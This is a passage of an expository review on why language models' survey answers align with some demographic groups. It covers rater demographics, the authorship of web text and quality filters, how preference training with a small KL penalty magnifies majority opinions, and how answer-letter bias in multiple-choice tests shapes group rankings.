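The choice of raters can matter only if people disagree for reasons other than carelessness, and they often do. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis by Zhang and others of two newer preference datasets. Raters disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were simple errors.

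The skew among InstructGPT's raters may have had a smaller effect, because most of their work had little to do with contested opinions. Among the prompts used to train its reward model, the program that learns to predict raters' preferences, 7.7% asked for opinionated content and 1.1% for a moral judgement. Raters' politics could still have influenced their choices on other prompts.

OpenAI also tested how well the preferences of some raters predicted those of others. It divided the raters into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by new raters. Replacing one contractor with another from the same pool therefore made little difference. Since the whole pool was young, educated and screened for agreement with the researchers, the result is weak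 evidence of what would happen if OpenAI hired older or less educated raters.

### What developers have disclosed since

OpenAI had published rater demographics before. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reported that its raters varied in age, education and nationality but were more likely to be White and American. Anthropic released similar figures in 2022. After that, AI developers largely stopped publishing this information.

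Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, searched the public documents for six model families from five companies, covering releases up to August 2025. Anthropic's 2022 raters all lived in the United States. About 68% were White, about 80% were 45 or younger, and more than 70% had a degree. For its later models, Anthropic said only that outside platforms recruited and managed the workers. OpenAI gave no further information about its raters from GPT-4 onward. Meta described the reading, writing and judgement tests it set for people who worked on Llama 2, but did not say how many people there were or who they were. Google said it considered diversity of age, gender presentation and ethnicity for "certain" data projects, without saying whether these included preference data. Chalkidis found nothing about how raters were chosen for Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen.

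A developer's user base can be far more varied than a team of 40 contractors. By January 2024, people in 193 countries could give OpenAI feedback, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) treats as a significant improvement. But the number of countries doesn't show which users give feedback. If most of it came from young professionals, the much larger sample would still have the old skew.

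Developers also rely less on human judgements than they used to. According to Chalkidis, model-generated examples now make up most of the data for this stage of training in some model families, including Llama 3. Raters may still influence the result indirectly, because the models that generate the examples learned partly from earlier human feedback. Outsiders can't trace this effect without records of who supplied that feedback.

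Xu and colleagues compare building a preference dataset to running a survey, and they recommend that developers define a target population and recruit raters to fill quotas. The developers of most current models do not disclose who their raters were.

### Who writes the web text

Pre-training gives a model far more text than raters do, and some people write much more of that text than others. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues reviewed the sources that developers of early language models treated as good writing, including Wikipedia and news. A relatively small number of people write most of Wikipedia, and its editors are less likely to come from rural areas. In 2018, racial minorities made up 37% of the American population but 17% of newsroom staff.

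Another popular source was the set of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. In 2016, 71% of Reddit users were male, 59% were aged 18 to 29, and 43% called themselves liberal, while 19% called themselves conservative. These users chose the pages but mostly didn't write them. In an open copy of this collection, 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents, and the largest contributors were British and American news organisations.

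Developers also take text from general crawls of the web, which include advertisements, error messages and spam. To remove these, many use a quality filter, which scores each page and removes some or all of the low-scoring ones. The GPT-3 filter was a classifier trained to distinguish Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages from random web pages. It gave high scores to pages that resembled the Wikipedia, book and Reddit-linked text. If that text over-represents certain authors, the filter can carry the skew into the rest of the data.

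Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. They chose school newspapers because they could look up the wealth, education and population density of each school's area. The filter favoured articles from larger schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban places. In a statistical model that considered these traits together, each of the following raised a newspaper's average quality score by about 1 percentage point:

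- a doubling of local home values
- 17 points more adults with a degree
- 14 points more of the county's people living in urban areas
- four times as many students

These effects are small individually but add up. The same model predicts that a school in a fully urban county where 60% of adults have degrees would score about 11 points higher than one in a fully rural county where 20% do and homes cost a quarter as much. However, the model accounted for only 14% of the variation in scores.

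An article's topic mattered much more. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Articles that used "I", "we" or "you" scored 5 points lower. A filter like this keeps plenty of political argument but discards some writing in which people describe their own lives. Articles from reliable and unreliable news sources scored about the same, so the filter didn't select for accuracy.

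### Do other filters do the same?

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) extended the test to ten filters and 10.3 million websites. They used each site's "about" page to identify who had made it and, for individual authors, their occupations. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on all five filters that judged quality by resemblance to a reference collection. With a copy of GPT-3's filter, removing the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages eliminated 33% of those by home inspectors, while keeping only the highest-scoring tenth retained 38% of those by news correspondents.

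Subject matter explains much of this, because home inspectors write about houses, which Wikipedia mostly doesn't cover. Unexpectedly, the researchers found no significant link between a country's filter scores and its economic output. Individuals' pages also did better than organisations', although the researchers had expected the filters to favour organisations' polished writing. One set of rules removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations'.

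The largest geographical differences came from programs that identify English text. One program was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as a page associated with Northern Europe, even though Lucy and colleagues studied only pages that another program had already classified as probably English. Some of the rejected pages mixed languages, and others contained local names that the programs misclassified as foreign words. These programs can therefore exclude an English-speaking author in Asia from the data without anyone having judged the quality of the writing.

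Filters for offensive content create a different kind of gap. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, compared four filters on sentences that at least one of them had flagged. A list of sexual words flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. A list of slurs flagged 3.5% and 5.7%, so which group was flagged more often depended on the filter. Two student annotators would have kept 88.5% of the flagged material. The study counted sentences about a group, whoever wrote them, so it doesn't show how much of the group's own writing the filters removed.

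*SLAyiNG* (2025) suggests that quality filters may do more than toxicity filters to exclude queer slang. A small model was worse at predicting slang terms when the sentences containing them received low quality scores, but its performance had no significant relationship to toxicity scores. Unusual language could explain both the poor predictions and the low quality scores, since it is hard for the model to predict and differs from the filter's examples of good writing.

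Developers filter data in different ways. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) lists several datasets built without a quality filter, including RefinedWeb, and calls the value of such filters an open question. RefinedWeb's developers did use simpler rules about length and repetition, according to Lucy and colleagues. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes newer methods, such as using an existing language model to grade pages. Developers chose a small classifier for the DataComp for Language Models dataset because the resulting models did better on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, so a filter could raise the scores while removing people's opinions without developers noticing.

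### From the text to the model's opinions

Most of these studies examine only the data, but Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, also compared the data with the opinions of models trained on it. They used language models to classify samples from six openly available training datasets as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. In all six, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones.

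| Dataset | Used for | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pre-training OLMo 3 | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Later pre-training of OLMo 3, with more heavily filtered text | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pre-training Falcon 2 | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pre-training Pythia | 2.55 |
| SFT-Mix | Training OLMo 3 on example answers | 6.28 |
| DPO-Mix | Training OLMo 3 on preferences | 4.46 |

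The researchers then compared the documents and the models on eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state. Their stances were strongly correlated, at 0.88 where 1 is perfect. Most base models already showed the pattern, which suggests that much of it comes from pre-training.

This is the best evidence that the mix of opinions in the text carries over into the model. The correlation shows that models tend to support the policies favored in their training text, but the pre-training datasets were too similar on the eight issues to show whether a different mix would produce a different model. An even split between left and right is also not necessarily the right target, since nobody has established what ratio would match the views of the public.

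The table also offers little evidence that quality filters cause the political lean. The more heavily filtered Dolmino 3 has a slightly lower ratio than Dolma 3, and RefinedWeb leans left even though it was filtered without a quality classifier. The datasets differ in other ways too, so this comparison isn't conclusive.

### What the view predicts, and where the evidence falls short

If skewed samples are the cause, changing the sample should change the model's answers. Replacing half of a young rater pool with people over 65, while keeping the same base model, prompts and instructions, should bring the answers closer to older people's opinions. Adding more writing by rural authors to the pre-training text should likewise move a base model towards rural opinion. If large changes like these had no effect, the explanation would be wrong or at least incomplete.

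The evidence about raters is a resemblance rather than the result of such a test. Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the groups OpenAI's post-trained models fitted best were similar to the raters described in the InstructGPT paper. They don't conclude that the raters caused the pattern, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed the data or raters behind its commercial models.

The resemblance is also only partial. Both the raters and the groups the models fitted best were well educated, but OpenAI's published figures don't cover income, politics or religion, so we don't know whether the raters were wealthy or liberal. The indirect evidence on religion suggests a difference. Santurkar and colleagues found that the post-trained models fitted Muslims relatively poorly, yet more than a fifth of the surveyed raters came from Bangladesh, a mostly Muslim country. Bangladeshi raters may have different opinions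 from American Muslims, but if so, their nationality is also a poor guide to how they would influence a model's answers to American survey questions.

The age data fit this explanation badly, although age is the most quoted match between raters and models. The base model davinci, which had no raters, already matched the opinions of people over 65 less closely than those of people under 30, and the gap was smaller in text-davinci-003. If text-davinci-003's raters were as young as InstructGPT's, training on their preferences did not widen the gap.

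Davinci, the largest version of GPT-3, best matched the survey answers of people with low incomes and little schooling, even though GPT-3's quality filter favoured web text from wealthier and more educated places. This doesn't rule out an effect of authorship, because davinci's answers were widely spread, which may have helped it match groups whose own answers were more varied. But knowing who wrote the training text isn't enough to predict whose answers a model will match.

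## The view that training magnifies the majority opinion

A developer could recruit raters who mirror the population perfectly and still produce a lopsided model. Standard post-training combines all the raters' choices into one score for each response, then trains the model to favour the responses with the highest scores. Mathematically, this process can turn a modest majority among raters into near-unanimity in the model's answers.

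### From many raters to one reward

In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward model learns from raters' choices between pairs of responses to give each response a number, called its reward. Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model of pairwise choice, in which the probability that a rater picks response A over response B is

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

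Here r(A) and r(B) are the two rewards, and only the gap between them matters. If 60% of raters prefer A, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the reward gap is the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41.

The formula assigns each response a single reward for all raters. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this makes raters interchangeable and treats their disagreements as noise around a shared judgement. The reward gap between responses A and B is 0.41 whether every rater leans slightly towards A or 60% firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B.

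Pooling therefore hides how strongly people feel. In the table, two raters each judge the same pair of responses many times. The last column averages the reward gaps that would describe each rater separately.

| Rater 1 picks A | Rater 2 picks A | Pooled share for A | Average of the two raters' own gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.41 |
| 99% | 21% | 60% | 1.64 |
| 99.99% | 20.01% | 60% | 3.91 |

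The pooled data are identical in all three cases. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that no method using only such data can always recover the average reward, even with unlimited, representative comparisons from just two raters. Their proof uses only two responses, and they note that comparing many more responses can make the problem solvable.

### From a small lead to near-certainty

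The developer next trains the language model to produce responses with high rewards. Without any constraint, the model would earn the most reward by giving the top-scoring response every time. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that a 51% majority would then be enough to eliminate the other answer.

Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the language model as it was before this stage. The penalty is a number called beta multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. If training finds the best possible trade-off between reward and penalty, the result is

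probability of a response ∝ reference probability × e^(reward / beta)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". For two answers, training multiplies the starting odds by e^(gap / beta). If both answers start equally likely and the gap is 0.41, the odds of A become 1.5 at beta = 1, so A gets 60% of the outputs. At beta = 0.1, the odds become 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58, and A gets 98%.

| Raters who prefer A | A's share at beta = 1 | At beta = 0.5 | At beta = 0.1 | At beta = 0.01 |
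|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell report in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) that developers typically set beta between 0.01 and 0.1. They prove that the same arithmetic applies to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut that trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

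Developers have a good reason to keep beta small. Suppose a model gives a rude reply half the time, and 90% of raters prefer the polite one. At beta = 1 the model would still be rude in 10% of its replies. At beta = 0.1 rudeness would almost vanish, but a beta that low also removes minority opinions.

A small beta also makes the choice of raters more important. If 45% of a representative pool prefer A, the trained model gives A about 12% of the time at beta = 0.1. If a skewed pool raises A's support to 55%, the model gives it about 88% of the time. A 10-point error in the sample becomes a 76-point difference in the output. Skewed sampling and magnification are therefore compatible explanations, since the sample determines which opinion leads among the raters and magnification makes the model favour that opinion.

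Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for magnifying the majority opinion, whereas *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) blames reward maximisation itself and describes the penalty as merely opposing it. The second explanation fits the table better, because weakening the penalty makes the answers more lopsided. But Slocum and colleagues are right that the penalty both keeps the model close to its starting point and keeps its answers varied. A developer who strengthens the penalty to get more variety therefore also holds back everything else the model is supposed to learn.

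### The starting model can outvote the raters

In the examples so far, the reference model gives both answers equally often. If it gives A 10% of the time, training on a 60% majority for A raises that to just 14% at beta = 1, but to 87% at beta = 0.1. If the reference model never gives A, training will not introduce it, however many raters prefer it.

Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which training virtually disregards minority preferences. They prove that it can happen even when the reward model represents the raters' preferences perfectly, because the formula multiplies those preferences by the reference model's existing ones. Replacing the KL divergence with other measures from the same mathematical family doesn't remove the problem. A sufficiently one-sided reference model can also suppress an opinion that most raters hold, so the effect doesn't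 always favour the majority.

To see how one-sided real reference models are, Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of responses from two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. In many pairs, the reference model gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. This is weaker evidence about opinions than it appears, because Xiao and colleagues suggest that differences in length may explain the pattern. A long response usually has a far lower probability than a short one, since its probability is a product over more words.

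The proofs also assume that the model can represent any set of probabilities and that training finds the exact optimum. Developers often stop training before that point, which Xiao and colleagues say reduces the distortion without removing it.

### With three answers, the compromise can win

"Magnifying the majority" accurately describes training when raters choose between two answers. With more than two, the highest reward can go to an answer that isn't most raters' first choice. Halpern and colleagues show that, under ideal conditions, a pooled Bradley–Terry reward ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule. A response's Borda score is the share of raters who prefer it to each alternative, averaged across the alternatives.

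Suppose 55% of raters rank more public spending first, the same amount second, and less last. The other 45% rank the same amount first, less second, and more last.

| | Preferred to "more" | Preferred to "the same" | Preferred to "less" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| The same | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| Less | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

"The same" wins, although most raters' favourite is "more". With equal starting odds and beta = 0.1, fitting the rewards to these figures gives a model that answers "the same" 99.5% of the time. Critics of the Borda count have long complained that it favours bland options over ones people love or hate, and a chatbot trained this way could have the same fault.

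According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent developers replace each split judgement with the majority's choice before training the reward model, so a 60/40 split becomes 100/0. In the spending example, this changes the winner to "more", which beats each alternative 55 to 45. Two developers with identical raters could therefore produce models that give opposite answers.

The result also depends on which responses raters compare. If raters saw ten paraphrases of "more" instead of one, and chose between the paraphrases at random, "more" would average 50.9% and "the same" 50%, so "more" would win without anyone changing their mind. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard reward is sensitive to such near-duplicates, and they propose giving less weight to responses that closely resemble others. In a small test on one prompt, with language models standing in for raters, adding near-duplicates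 changed the standard reward significantly more than the reweighted one.

### A training experiment with the right proportions

Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, tested DPO on data designed to match the population. They took questions from GlobalOpinionQA and had GPT-3.5 write replies expressing each possible answer. They then built preference pairs in which the chosen replies followed the survey distribution for the United States, Pakistan or South Africa, and the rejected replies expressed randomly selected answers.

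The table shows the Jensen–Shannon distance between the opinions of one model, Pythia-2.8B, and those of each country, so lower is better. The last column gives the results for a method that Yao and colleagues designed to preserve the shares.

| Country | After training on example replies | After DPO | After Yao and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pakistan | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
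| South Africa | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

DPO made a fairly good match much worse in all three countries, and the smaller GPT-2 Large showed the same pattern. To test whether the answers moved towards the majority, which the distance alone doesn't show, Yao and colleagues tracked how strongly training favoured each chosen reply over the rejected one. This margin rose for replies expressing the most common opinion, but stayed negative and kept falling for those expressing the rarest.

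This is good evidence that a representative sample isn't enough. But both models are small and old, and a language model wrote all the replies. Some of the error may also be unrelated to majorities. For example, the DPO model answered "about right" to a question about the European Union's response to climate change, which wasn't one of the survey's options.

Text-davinci-003's near-certain answers are what the theory would predict, but they don't prove that magnification was the cause.

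### Whose opinions reward models reward

If pooling and magnification shape a model's opinions, the reward model should show which opinions training will favour. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) examined seven openly available reward models on the opinions of demographic groups. The main test used 493 OpinionQA questions and the same 60 American groups. Another used PRISM, a dataset of conversations between people and language models that records who took part.

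Elle had each reward model score every possible answer to a question separately. A standard formula converted the scores into shares adding up to 100%, which Elle compared with each group's opinion distribution. Because a reward model only scores text, it can't refuse to answer or reply in the wrong format, two common problems when researchers survey chatbots.

The choice of reward model affected the alignment score more than the choice of group did. On PRISM, the score for all participants together ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. But the reward models ranked the OpinionQA groups by alignment in similar orders. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.67, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relationship. The rankings were most similar for income bands (0.91), parties (0.83) and age bands (0.80), and less similar for education (0.42) and ethnicity (0.30).

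The reward models best matched the opinions of people from the American South and people with less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 and those who chose "other" as their party also ranked high, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low. Most reward models matched a group's opinions less well when the prompt described that group.

These rankings look more like those of the base model davinci than those of OpenAI's later models. This may be because Elle's conversion from rewards to shares, which is equivalent to setting beta to 1 with equal starting odds, leaves out the sharpening that happens when a developer trains a language model on the rewards. A sharpened model might fit different groups best.

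In the formula for the optimum, the sizes of the gaps between rewards matter as well as their order. This contradicts Elle's argument that reward models with the same preference rankings would produce the same language model. At beta = 0.1, a 51% majority and a 60% majority produce the same ranking of two answers, but the majority's preferred answer gets a 60% share in the first case and 98% in the second.

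The agreement between the seven reward models is also weaker evidence than seven independent results would be, because three of the models came from one project, OpenAssistant. Elle ran the models between March and November 2024 but didn't train any language models on their rewards. The study therefore shows what these reward models favour, but not how training on their rewards would change a chatbot.

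### Changing the training objective

If the objective causes the distortion, developers could change the objective and keep the same raters. Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with an entropy bonus. They prove that the best solution then gives each response exactly the share the reward model implies, so a 60/40 split among raters stays 60/40 in the output.

In practice, the first version produced gibberish because the bonus encourages variety among all possible strings of words, nearly all of which are meaningless. Xiao and colleagues therefore restricted it to responses with reasonably high probability under the reference model. For Llama-2-7B, the divergence between the language model's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57. Perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, worsened modestly, from 4.82 to 5.64. The responses also more than doubled in length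 and, despite the closer match in preferences, became less varied by the paper's own entropy measure.

Slocum and colleagues keep the penalty but split it in two, with one setting for closeness to the reference model and another, alpha, for variety. For two answers, the odds become

new odds = (starting odds)^(beta / alpha) × (raters' odds)^(1 / alpha)

Setting alpha equal to beta gives the standard method. Setting alpha to 1 preserves the raters' shares, apart from any remaining pull from the reference model. In the earlier example, the reference model gives A 10% of the time and 60% of raters prefer it. With beta at 0.1 and alpha at 1, the trained model gives A about 55% of the time, which is much closer to the raters' 60% than the standard method's 14% or 87%.

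They tested the method on Mistral-7B and found that it increased variety with less damage to quality than the usual technique of making word choice more random. Quality still fell as variety increased, so their best results came from settings between the standard method and full proportionality. A developer who wants both variety and quality will probably have to accept some magnification of the majority opinion.

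*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse* proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the model's current probability of producing it. Rare outcomes then earn a larger reward, which counteracts the tendency of a small lead to grow.

Other fixes change how training combines raters' preferences. MaxMin-RLHF, described in *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025), sorts raters into groups and learns a separate reward for each. It treats the groups' preferences as unrelated, which wastes data when they partly agree. *SharedRep-RLHF* adds a component shared by all the groups, so data from larger groups can help the model learn a small group's reward.

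These methods need to tell the groups apart, but many datasets don't record who the raters were. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) instead looks for a few underlying directions of preference in anonymous comparisons, then combines them to suit an individual user. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) also tries to keep conflicting preferences separate. Its test used 60 simulated raters who wanted concise, detailed or technical responses, and these differences are much more clear-cut than people's disagreements about politics.

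A separate reward for each group doesn't prevent flattening. If 60% of a group prefer A, standard training on that group's reward alone still produces A 98% of the time at beta = 0.1, so the model would rarely produce the answer the other 40% prefer.

To represent disagreement within a group, Yao and colleagues train the model to choose an opinion first, in the proportions found in the survey, and then write a reply expressing it. This worked well in their experiment, but it requires a separate model for each group and data in which every reply is labeled with the opinion behind it.

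### When one answer is right

Developers often want a model to favour the majority. Suppose 80% of raters choose Canberra as the capital of Australia and 20% choose Sydney. A model that preserved those shares would be wrong a fifth of the time. If most raters know the answer and the rest make scattered mistakes, magnifying the majority removes the mistakes. Slocum and colleagues suggest this may be why too much variety lowered quality in their experiments. Xiao and colleagues require a model to match the raters' shares only on questions without a single correct answer.

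The defence is weaker for difficult factual questions, because the most popular approach may be wrong. Slocum and colleagues gave models up to 128 attempts at mathematics problems. Standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems, but their more varied model was more likely to eventually solve the hard ones. With all 128 attempts, it beat DPO by 10% on the hard problems in one set of school mathematics questions.

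The defence fails for questions of value. If 60% of people want more public spending, the other 40% haven't made a mistake that training should correct. A developer may still have reasons to give one answer, but the size of the majority doesn't show that the answer is true.

The standard method can't distinguish carelessness from conviction, because a 60/40 split produces the same reward gap in either case. Developers could learn more by showing raters the same pair of responses twice. Raters who are guessing will often change their answers, while those with a settled opinion will mostly repeat them. But this test can't separate opinions from firmly held false beliefs, since a rater who is sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia will also give the same answer both times.

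## The view that the test produces the pattern

Some researchers think the test, rather than a model's data or training, may explain why the model scores lower for people over 65. They argue that lettered multiple-choice questions would rank demographic groups in much the same way even if the model had no opinions.

### Putting census questions to 43 models

The fullest case for this view comes from Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2024). They put 25 multiple-choice questions from the 2019 American Community Survey to 43 base and post-trained models, ranging in size from 110 million parameters up to GPT-3 and GPT-4. The questions covered topics such as sex, schooling, health insurance and income. As in OpinionQA, they read each model's answer from the probabilities it assigned to the option letters. They then compared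 the results with the Census Bureau's records for about 3.2 million people.

Census questions make a useful check because their true answers vary widely in entropy, a measure of how evenly answers are spread over the options. Normalised entropy is 1 when every option is equally likely and 0 when one option takes everything. Americans divide almost equally between male and female, but very few gave birth in the past 12 months. A model that responded to the content of these questions would spread its answers much more evenly on the question about sex than on the one about births. The base models' answers were about equally spread on both. How evenly a model answered depended mostly on its size, with larger models giving more even answers whatever the question.

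### The pull of the letter A

The researchers suspected that the models were responding to the letters. If a model ignores the order of the options, shuffling them should give the letter A half the probability on a two-option question and a quarter on a four-option question. All the models departed substantially from these shares. Those with a few billion parameters or fewer often chose A almost regardless of what it stood for, and post-training didn't noticeably weaken the bias.

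Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested a set of open models with the answer letters and positions shuffled independently, to separate their effects. The letter usually mattered more than the position. They guessed that this was because many English sentences begin with the word "A", so they relabelled option B as "I", another common opening word. Small models then preferred "I". Using letters such as R, S and N reduced the letter bias somewhat, but the models' preference for certain positions grew.

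*GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, treats the size of such biases as well established and their direction as disputed. Neither telling a model that the options are in random order nor asking it to reason first removes the bias. *GYROval* recommends shuffling the options as the one workable remedy for models that outsiders can reach only through a company's service and that return only text.

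Letter bias is much smaller in the best recent models. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Claude answered questions about military escalation 29,580 times, with five options in random order, and chose option A 22.1% of the time instead of the expected 20%. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), shuffling the options changed between 0.5% and 6.2% of leading models' answers to law school admission questions, compared with 25% to 30% for small models. The law school questions have right answers, so the letter probably matters less there than it does for opinion questions. Even so, letter bias is a more serious objection to the results from 2023 than to tests of today's leading models.

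### What averaging removes and what it hides

To cancel the bias, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues asked a model each question with the answer choices in every possible order, then averaged the answers. They limited the number of orders for long questions and for OpenAI's models. They illustrate the method with the question about giving birth.

| Order of options | Probability of A | Probability of B | Share for "yes" |
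|---|---|---|---|
| A. Yes, B. No | 0.82 | 0.11 | 88% |
| A. No, B. Yes | 0.80 | 0.15 | 16% |
| Average | | | 52% |

After this correction, base models of every size split their answers nearly evenly among the options on every question. Post-trained models varied more from question to question, but their answers were generally still more even than those of Americans. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

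A model may split its answers evenly because it has no preference, or because its letter bias is strong enough to hide one. Suppose a model favours "no" over "yes" by 3 to 1, so that without letter bias "no" would get 75%. Suppose also that the letter A multiplies an option's odds by 50. "No" then gets 99% when it comes first (odds of 150 to 1) and 6% when it comes second (3 to 50). The average is about 52%, which almost completely hides the preference. If the letter only doubled the odds, the average would be 73%. Near-even answers from small models with a strong letter bias are therefore weak evidence that they have no opinions. The correction works better for large models, where the bias is weaker.

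Another weakness of the census questions as a test of opinion is that they ask for facts about an unspecified person. An even split between the options is a sensible answer to "What is this person's sex?" Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore repeated the work with the Pew questions from OpinionQA and the international questions from GlobalOpinionQA, and found the same patterns.

### How an even guess favours some groups

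Near-even answers affect the ranking of groups because of how the alignment score works. In the earlier example of a group that divided 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% over four options, a model that put 99% on the favourite answer scored 0.67, and a guesser that gives every option 25% would score higher.

| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not too much | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group, running total | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
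| Even guess, running total | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Gap | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0 |

The gaps add up to 0.50. Dividing by 3 gives 0.17, so the even guess scores 0.83. The even guess contains no information about the group, but it scores higher than a model that identified the group's most popular answer.

The score for the same guess also depends on the group. The next table compares the guess with a model that always chooses the first option, for a divided group and for a group whose members mostly agree.

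| | Answers to the four options | Even guess | Always the first option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided group | 30%, 30%, 20%, 20% | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| United group | 70%, 20%, 5%, 5% | 0.65 | 0.85 |

An even guess across the answer options matches a divided group better than a united one. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that nearly every model appeared to fit a group better the more evenly that group's answers were spread, whether the groups were American states, Pew's demographic groups or whole countries.

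This accounts for several of the best-known results from OpinionQA. On the Pew questions, people with low incomes have the most even answers of any income band. The same is true of moderates among ideological groups, and of Protestants and Catholics among religious groups. Santurkar and colleagues found that the base models fitted these groups best. People over 65 have the least even answers of any age band, and widowed people have the least even of any marital status. Every model fitted these two groups poorly. A base model would match them poorly even if its training text contained plenty of their writing. The explanation also accounts for why davinci seemed to match poorer people despite a filter that favoured text from wealthier places.

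Entropy is only a rough guide to these scores because it ignores the order of the options. If a group splits evenly between the first two of four options, the even guess scores 0.67. If it splits evenly between the two extremes, the entropy is the same but the score is 0.83.

An even guess can appear to have a political leaning. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, calculated the errors of such a guess on 59 Pew questions about the economy. Their figures convert to alignment scores of 0.83 for very conservative people and 0.74 for very liberal people. Ada, the small OpenAI base model in OpinionQA, has a gap in the same direction, with scores of 0.811 and 0.791. That gap alone does not show that ada is conservative.

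### Mongolia and the United States

The problem also affects comparisons between countries. *Speak vs. Know* ranks 66 countries and regions by how closely their World Values Survey answers match percentages that models state in writing. Mongolia came second for OLMo-3.1-32B, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. The table compares OLMo's scores with those of an even guess. The last column shows the model's improvement over the even guess as a share of the improvement a perfect score would represent.

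| | Even guess | OLMo | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.800 | 0.892 | 46% |
| Mongolia | 0.863 | 0.888 | 18% |
| Myanmar | 0.750 | 0.767 | 7% |

Mongolia ranks high mostly because Mongolians' answers are evenly spread. The United States barely outscores Mongolia in the raw scores, but its lead is large when scores are compared with a guess that spreads answers evenly across the options. Myanmar's score is low partly because opinion there is less evenly spread, but OLMo also does hardly better than an even guess. OLMo was asked how people might respond, so the figures measure how well it can predict opinion, not which view it gives by default.

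A ranking can have this problem even when several models agree on it. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compared the stated answers of ten models with those of individual Europeans. The models' average scores ranged from 0.581 to 0.745, but the groups that scored above or below a model's average were similar across models. The models may share opinions because they learned from similar text, but their rankings could also be similar because all ten were compared with the same groups, some of which are more united in their answers than others.

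### Why a confident model may reverse the ranking

The finding that post-training moved models towards liberal, educated and wealthier people needs a different explanation, because text-davinci-003's answers were far from evenly spread. In the table of two groups, the model that always chooses the first option fits the united group better, while the even guess fits the other group better.

This could explain some of the shift between davinci and text-davinci-003. Wealthier people's answers are less evenly spread than poorer people's, so a model that became more confident could fit them relatively better without changing which answer it preferred. This works only if the model chooses the option that wealthier people favour. It explains the political lean less convincingly, because a confident model has to favour one side's answers, and conservatives' favourite answers were just as available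 as liberals'.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that letter bias caused the shift in OpenAI's models. They tested three large chat models, Llama 2 70B Chat and two versions of Llama 3 Instruct. With the Pew options in their original order, these models didn't follow the usual link between a group's entropy and its score. Once the researchers averaged over all the orders, the models did follow it, and their results closely resembled those of the matching base models. Averaging might also remove the shift in OpenAI's models.

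That remains a guess, because the researchers left OpenAI's models, including the two that had shown the shift clearly, out of the Pew test to save money. Santurkar and colleagues had already repeated their own analysis with the options in a different order, and they report that their results held. The gap between young and old people in text-davinci-003 did widen, as the entropy explanation would predict, so the original order had been understating that gap.

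### The letter and the written answer

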